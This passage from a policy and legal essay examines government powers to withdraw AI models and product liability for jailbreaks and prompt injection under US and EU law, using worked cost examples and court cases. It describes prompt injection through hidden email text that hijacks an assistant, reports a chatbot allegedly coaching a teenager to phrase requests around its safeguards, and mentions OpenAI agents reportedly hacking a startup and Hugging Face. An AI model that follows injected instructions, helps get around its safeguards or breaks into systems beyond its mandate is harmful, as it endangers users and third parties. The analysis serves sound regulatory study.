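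The GPT-5.6 arrangement did have one advantage over the Fable order, in that nobody lost a product they were already using. Delaying a hosted model's release will usually do less damage than withdrawing it afterwards. But delay can't replace a power to withdraw, since people will keep finding jailbreaks after release.

Some members of Congress want to create that power. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary and subject to compulsory disclosure and judicial review. Those conditions would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaints about what happened in June.

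### Who can order one in the EU

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

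The Act requires more procedure than Anthropic got. Before demanding that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission has to evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers suitable measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's new classifier could have been one such measure. The developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, although the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an emergency.

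Separate rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate their output, so recruitment software that approves anyone who hides the right sentence in a CV could breach the Act. If it does, the company that provides it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If a national authority finds the breach instead, it can set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

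That is much stricter than the FDA's 60 days, but no provider has had to comply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### What users lose

Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion told the court every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, though it had used the model for at most three days. This is a little hard to believe, since the company had managed without Fable 5 until June 9 and Anthropic's older models remained available. But it may have rebuilt its product around the new model or made promises to its customers. A company that had relied on a model for a year would have a much better case.

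Security teams also lost access to Mythos, which Anthropic's partners had been using to find and repair flaws in their own software. Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is poor evidence about the jailbreak, but it is better evidence about the harm done by the withdrawal, which they were in a position to know.

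Some of the people affected had no say in the decision. A British member of parliament said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and several European politicians concluded that their countries shouldn't depend on technology that a foreign government can switch off.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total cost, but an example shows how quickly small losses add up. Suppose that 10 million people use a model at work and that switching to the next best one costs each of them $2 a day in lost time. The cost of a 19-day withdrawal is

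10 million × $2 × 19 = $380 million

The withdrawal could still be worth it. If leaving the model online for those 19 days carried a 1% chance of an attack that did $50 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $500 million. But withdrawing the model prevents that loss only if the attacker can't do the same thing with another model. If Anthropic's comparison was right about the reported technique, users lost access for 19 days with almost no security benefit. A government that wants to order a withdrawal should therefore run that comparison first, which takes days at most when the models are already available.

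### Falling back to an older model

A developer can often avoid fully withdrawing a model by using an older one for some or all of the work. Fable 5, for example, launched with safeguards that sent some requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to Opus 4.8, according to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*.

On June 12 Anthropic could have widened this fallback to cover every request to find or repair flaws in code. Programmers would have complained, but other work, such as translating contracts, would not have been affected. If 5% of requests were affected and the cost was proportional, the $380 million in the example would fall to $19 million. Widening the fallback would also have been much quicker than training a new classifier. It is unknown whether officials would have accepted this, but the FDA accepts compensating controls of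 this sort while a manufacturer works on a repair.

Falling back to an older model helps only if that model is less dangerous at the task. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so someone who tries Amazon's technique today may get much the same help from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that the technique was harmless, the new classifier mainly inconveniences honest programmers. The fallback is useful if the technique could also have made Fable 5 do harder tasks, because Opus 4.8 is worse at those.

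Rolling every user back to the previous model is a blunter remedy, and it may increase the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, resists injected instructions much better than its predecessor. If someone found a serious jailbreak in Astra and OpenAI moved everyone to the older model, a stranger could more easily control the accountant's assistant. A regulator would have to compare how well the two models resist both jailbreaks and prompt injection before ordering a rollback.

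The older model also has to be ready to use. Its developer may have retired it and reassigned the computers that ran it, and a deployer may have changed its product in ways that the older model can't handle. A rule could require developers of the most capable models to keep one earlier version available, with up-to-date classifiers, and to tell deployers which one so they can test it in advance.

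### Copies that stay in circulation

This worked because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Withdrawing an open-weight model would only stop new downloads from the developer. Moussouris expects open-weight and foreign models to match the abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos within months, and US export controls on Anthropic don't affect those models.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work even after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A cloud company that runs the model for thousands of customers is an obvious chokepoint, since one order to that company would affect all of them. The order wouldn't affect an attacker who runs the model on his own machine.

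American courts may limit these options further. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In earlier cases, courts also treated published computer code as protected speech, and a model's weights are closer to published code than a chatbot on a company's servers is.

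A power to withdraw models applies most fully to developers who keep their weights private, who are also best able to fix their models. If governments use it often and for minor flaws, some customers will move to open-weight models because nobody can switch those off, and later fixes may then not reach those customers. For open-weight models, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights, and a regulator that wants a say in it has to test the model before release.

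## Who pays when a known flaw causes harm

Withdrawing a model doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. They usually have to sue, and their chances depend on what they lost, which company they sue and where. A company that expects to be held liable for the damage also has a reason to fix a flaw before anyone orders it to.

### The three kinds of defect in US law

US product liability is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which isn't binding but has influenced many courts. The Restatement divides defects into three kinds:

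| Kind of defect | Meaning | The hospital jailbreak | The accountant's prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its intended design | Rare, for example if the classifier wasn't running on one server | Rare, for example if an approval step failed to load for some customers |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it | Possible, if better safeguards were available at an acceptable cost | Likely, if the assistant could send mail anywhere without approval |
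| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Hardly relevant, since the attacker is the one who would read the warning | Possible, if nobody told her that a stranger's email could control the assistant |

Most cases about jailbreaks and prompt injection will probably be about design defects rather than manufacturing defects. Victims would prefer to claim a manufacturing defect, because a company is liable for one however careful it was. They could argue that a model departs from its intended design whenever it complies with a request it was trained to refuse. This argument probably fails, because every customer gets the same model with the same weakness. The developer built the model it meant to build, but the model works less well than the developer hoped.

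### The reasonable alternative design

In most states, a victim who claims a design defect has to show that the company could have used a reasonable alternative. For the accountant's assistant, the obvious alternative is a button that asks her to approve mail to a new address. Suppose that each of the 2,000 firms using the assistant sends five such emails a day, 250 days a year, and that each approval takes five seconds of someone's time at $40 an hour. The yearly cost is

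2,000 × 5 × 250 × 5 seconds ≈ 3,470 hours ≈ $139,000

In the earlier example, these firms lost $2 million to theft. If the button would have prevented that loss, it is worth its cost as long as the chance of such an attack in a given year is above about 7%. The test calls for roughly this comparison, though juries rarely do the calculation.

The hospital has a harder case. It could use FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models to show that better safeguards were available. But it also has to prove that those safeguards would have stopped this man, who could have switched to another company's model. The developer would add that stricter safeguards also block honest programmers, which counts against the alternative design.

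Victims can win more easily in California, where several of the largest AI companies are based. A victim there can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the victim can prove that the design caused the injury, and the company must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Warnings and recalls after the sale

A company may also have to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale. Under the Restatement, this duty applies if a reasonable seller would give the warning, which depends on four conditions:

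- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- The warning can reach them and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The email assistant meets all four conditions. The software firm has every customer's address, and the customers can disconnect their mailboxes. The jailbreak doesn't meet the second and third, because nobody can tell which hospital a criminal will attack, and a hospital could do little in response to a warning. Some states haven't adopted this duty to warn, and others apply it more narrowly.

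US courts seldom require a recall. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or government order requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Courts worry that a general duty to recall would force companies to take back old products whenever they developed a safer one, and they think regulators are better placed to weigh the costs. The rule about careless recalls makes sense for cases like Abbott's defibrillators, where a half-finished repair led to painful shocks, but it also gives a company worried about liability a small reason not to start a recall.

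These rules assume that the seller no longer has the product. A developer that hosts its own model supplies it again with every request, so a court might ask whether the version supplied on the day of the harm was reasonably safe. If it did, the developer couldn't argue that it had no duty to recall. The question is open, but this approach seems more sensible, since the developer can replace a hosted classifier without retrieving anything from customers.

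### Garcia and whether a chatbot is a product

This applies only if an AI model counts as a product. Courts have traditionally not treated ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court suggested that software might be different.

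The best-known ruling on chatbots is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She blamed his long, intimate conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas the characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

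This distinction probably helps the accountant more than the hospital, because sending invoices to a stranger is an action rather than an idea. A program that locks up files is text, so the developer would compare it to the mushroom book. The hospital could reply that it objects to the missing safeguard, whatever the text says. The ruling in *Garcia* doesn't settle this, because the case didn't involve a jailbreak.

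The case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with claims often recover only part of what it owes them. The risk that a company can't pay the people it harms is an argument for requiring insurance.

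### Raine and the misuse defence

*Raine v. OpenAI* comes much closer to a jailbreak. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, which it said included getting around the safeguards in breach of its terms of use. His parents say the chatbot itself had told him how to phrase requests so that it would respond.

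The case was still awaiting trial when OpenAI filed that answer, and other families have continued to sue. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit that also blames the chatbot's design. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

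Misuse that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen can defeat a claim entirely. Foreseeable misuse normally just reduces the compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the blame. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), GM argued that it didn't make cars for crashing, but the court ruled that crashes are foreseeable and that a car's design should take them into account.

Jailbreaks are at least as foreseeable. Developers pay people to find them, publish how often they succeed, and forbid them in their terms of use. A developer could hardly claim in court that it did not foresee a jailbreak, especially if the method had appeared in its own product's output.

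A better precedent for the developers is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, even if it could have foreseen the change, because it had sold a safe machine that someone else then altered. But a person who jailbreaks a hosted model doesn't alter it, since he only enters text the way the product allows. The comparison fits an open-weight model much better if a user has trained away its refusals.

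The hospital also has to show that the developer is liable even though a criminal carried out the attack. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they make an exception when the precaution was needed because of the risk of that crime. A safeguard against writing ransomware exists only to stop criminals, so the exception seems to apply. Still, a court may hesitate to make one company pay for all the harm its customers do to strangers, and no settled line of AI cases sets a limit on that liability.

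The accountant doesn't have this problem. She only asked for a summary of her mail.

### Hackable products that hurt nobody

A liability claim generally can't succeed until the flaw has caused harm. In July 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners then sued in *Flynn v. FCA*. Nobody had hacked their cars, so they argued that they had paid too much for vehicles with a security flaw. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the owners had produced no evidence that they overpaid. Another appeals court had rejected a similar suit against Toyota and General Motors, *Cahen v. Toyota*, in 2017. It considered the risk of hacking too speculative because the owners didn't allege that anyone had hacked a car outside a controlled setting.

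Under the Jeep ruling, future owners might still get some money back if an economist could show that buyers would have paid $200 less had they known about the flaw, for instance by comparing prices before and after the news. But they would only get money, and a firm that uses the same assistant as the accountant and hasn't yet lost any invoices would have little chance of using product liability to force a repair.

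The US government has recovered money even when no one was injured, by treating a product's poor security as a false claim by the seller. Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, agreed in 2025 to pay $9.8 million over equipment it sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina knowingly neglected security when designing and monitoring the software, didn't adequately correct features that made it vulnerable, and falsely claimed to meet recognized standards.

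The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly cheat the government, so the government didn't need to show that a patient had been injured. Illumina settled before any court ruled on the allegations. It denied them and said it had settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty, as SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports.

The government could use the same approach against an AI company that sold it a model and misrepresented how well the model resisted jailbreaks. But the approach protects only the government's own money, and it depends on what the company promised, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that admits its model is easy to jailbreak.

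### The EU's new rules

The EU has replaced its product liability law of 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a victim to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several articles seem almost written for security flaws:

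| Subject | Rule | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet | 4 |
| Security | Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective | 7 |
| Missing updates | A company can't excuse itself by saying that the defect arose after release, if the defect is a lack of safety updates that were within its control | 11 |
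| Hackers | A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim | 13 |
| Terms of use | A contract can't limit or exclude liability to the victim | 15 |

The directive makes a company pay if a missing update leaves its product defective and the defect causes covered damage, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. "Control" includes the ability to send updates, so a developer that hosts its model clearly has control. A company isn't liable under Article 11 for missing updates to copies it can't reach, although it may still be liable for a defect that existed at release. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt altogether. This exemption might cover a hobbyist's open-weight model, but probably not one that a company releases to attract paying customers. A business that builds an exempt model into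 its own product is liable for the model's defects.

Most victims would struggle to prove that a language model is defective. If a victim shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Companies dislike these presumptions, though they can try to rebut them. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply the presumptions.

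A company can still escape liability if the best scientific and technical knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect at any point while the company controlled the product. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. This defence will rarely work for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly for years, but it might work for an entirely new kind of attack.

Jailbreaks fit the directive less well. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children, and a company can't avoid liability just by warning of the dangers. That would help a family like the Raines. But information isn't a product under the directive, so a developer may argue, as it would in the US, that the harm came from the content of an answer. A patient harmed by the hospital attack also couldn't rely on the presumption that a product is defective when an obvious malfunction causes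 harm during foreseeable use. For this presumption, only lawful behavior counts as foreseeable, and asking for ransomware to attack a hospital isn't lawful.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later update may bring an older product under the new rules. But the directive requires the update to be a substantial modification, such as one that changes the product's purpose in a way the company hadn't foreseen and increases the risk. Most security patches won't qualify, so fixing an old product usually won't expose a company to the new law.

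EU countries also have to write the directive into their own law by that date, and several will be late. Hungary did so in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker. The German parliament scheduled its vote for October 8, 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having no known public progress. Victims generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. A Spanish victim may therefore have to use the old law for a while, although courts should interpret that law in line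 with the directive as far as they can.

### A flaw known for 70 days

Suppose that the accountant's assistant comes onto the market in January 2027. On March 1 a researcher tells the software firm that hidden text in an email can control it. The firm confirms this and informs the developer, but neither company does anything. On May 10, 70 days after the report, a stranger uses the flaw against three people:

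| Loss | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A company that is the accountant's client receives a fake invoice and pays the stranger $5,000 | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| A user loses family photos because the assistant deleted them | Uncertain, since courts may not treat digital files as property | Covered, if he can't restore them for free |
| A patient asks for the dose in his doctor's email, gets a figure ten times too high and spends a week in hospital | Covered, if he proves a defect | Covered |

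The accountant's client suffers the loss most like those caused by real prompt injection attacks, and neither system helps it much. US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The client has no contract with the software firm, and the accountant's contract may limit her own claim to, say, the $360 she pays for a year's subscription. The EU directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and it excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy unless they result from damage it covers. The client might sue the accountant or try a negligence claim. If the invoices contained personal data, EU data protection law may give the people whose data it was a separate claim.

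ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will have to bear any resulting losses.

The 70-day delay matters more in the US than in the EU. The patient's lawyer could use it to show negligence, and perhaps to ask for punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish especially bad conduct. The lawyer might mention the FDA's 60-day period for device repairs, which doesn't bind an AI company but which a jury might find a reasonable comparison. In the EU, the companies would be liable even if the patient had taken the dose on the day of the report, as long as the assistant was already defective. The delay there mainly makes it easier to prove the defect and harder to raise any defence.

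Both companies may have to pay. Under the directive, the software firm is the manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own name, and the developer is the supplier of a component. If the component was also defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can divide the cost between themselves. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the firm's design or instructions. US law is broadly similar: a component supplier is normally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the product.

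In the invoice case, the developer could reasonably argue that the firm should never have let the assistant send mail without approval. That argument is weaker in the patient's case, because the assistant only gave a wrong answer, and requiring approval for its actions wouldn't have prevented that. The firm could have had the model process each email separately, so that a stranger's message couldn't affect what it reported about the doctor's, but the developer's failure to train the model to resist such text matters more here.

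The result would change if the firm had warned its customers on day 10 and told them to switch the assistant off. A patient who ignored a clear warning might lose part of his compensation in both systems. If his injuries cost $40,000 and a court found him 20% responsible, he would get $32,000. The warning would have taken the firm an afternoon and given him a chance to avoid the injury, though it wouldn't have made the defective assistant safe.

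### Whether liability discourages reports

Companies sometimes argue that liability makes them less willing to hear about flaws. A report proves that the company knew, and that knowledge can create a duty to warn, support punitive damages or turn a mistaken claim into a knowingly false one. A lawyer might therefore advise a client not to publish an address for reporting flaws.

Whether that advice pays depends on a simple comparison. Let R be the cost of repairing a flaw, p the chance of a harmful attack, L the loss it would cause, and q the share of that loss that a company which ignored the report would have to pay on average. Ignoring reports is cheaper when

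p × q × L < R

If the repair costs $50,000 and there is a 10% chance of an attack that causes $2 million in injuries, ignoring reports of the flaw is cheaper for the company when q, the share of the harm it expects to pay for, is below 25%. Under a rule based on fault, q may well be that low if the company can claim it didn't know about the flaw. Courts can raise q by asking what the company should have known, as US law often does. Under a rule without fault, such as the EU's, not knowing is no defense, and q depends mainly on how many victims sue and win. For the theft of invoices, q is close to zero in both systems, so liability gives the company almost no reason either to read reports or to ignore them.

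The evidence is thin, but it doesn't suggest that liability is the main reason companies refuse reports. Medical device makers have faced product liability for decades, while the AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined had faced very few such suits. If fear of lawsuits were decisive, the device makers should be clearly less likely to have a public channel for reports, but the rates are similar (68% of device makers in MedCrypt's count and 64% of the AI companies). The comparison is rough, since the device makers are large and US law now requires them to have disclosure procedures.

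Liability can also lead people to report flaws. Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, began the case against the company with a lawsuit and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. An executive who decides to ignore a flaw has to consider that a colleague may be paid for revealing it.

The law already limits how a company's repairs can be used against it. In US federal courts, a victim generally can't use a repair made after the injury to prove that the product was defective. Similarly, under the EU directive, courts can't call a product defective only because the company later released an update. The US rule doesn't cover repairs or internal messages from before the injury, which are often the most damaging evidence.

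Legislators could go further and give full immunity to companies that promptly report and repair a flaw. This would be a strong incentive, but a patient hurt on day 20 of a 60-day repair would get nothing, even though the company profited from the product that hurt him. EU countries couldn't offer such immunity for damage that the directive covers, because Article 15 forbids national law from limiting liability to victims.

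Lawmakers could instead keep reports out of court, as US law does for some information that companies share about threats, but that would leave victims with less proof. The EU takes the opposite approach and lets victims get the evidence they need from the company.

A narrower protection seems better. A company that acknowledges a report, warns its customers and fixes the flaw by a set deadline could be exempt from fines and punitive damages but still have to compensate anyone who was hurt. A company that ignored the report would lose this protection, and courts could presume that its product was defective. This would give companies a financial reason to act on reports without reducing victims' compensation. The company would need a dated record of the report, and the researcher should be able to get a copy.

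### Bills on AI liability

Two US Senate bills would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over unreasonable designs and missing warnings. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it might help the accountant's client. The bill is weaker on prompt injection because the deployer often controls the best fix. A software firm that connects an unmodified model to a mailbox, with no approval step, might argue that it hadn't changed the model.

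Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from lawsuits over errors their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use it to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and update that information within 30 days of discovering an important new kind of failure. The deadline is a good idea because it ties the protection to disclosure. But the bill doesn't require developers to repair the failures they disclose, so the professional may have to pay for a flaw that only the developer can fix. The protection wouldn't cover reckless conduct, which might include ignoring a report for 70 days.

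Since January 2026, companies in California can't defend themselves by saying that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly to blame, so the misuse defence remains available.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer. Such rules might help the hospital if they also covered attacks that a user directs, but not the accountant, because her assistant needed no hacking skill to forward her mail.

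The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault easier to prove under national law, including for some losses that the product liability directive doesn't cover. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims such as the accountant. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Socialists, also discusses how to divide responsibility among the companies behind an AI product.

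The US bills have less time, because any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
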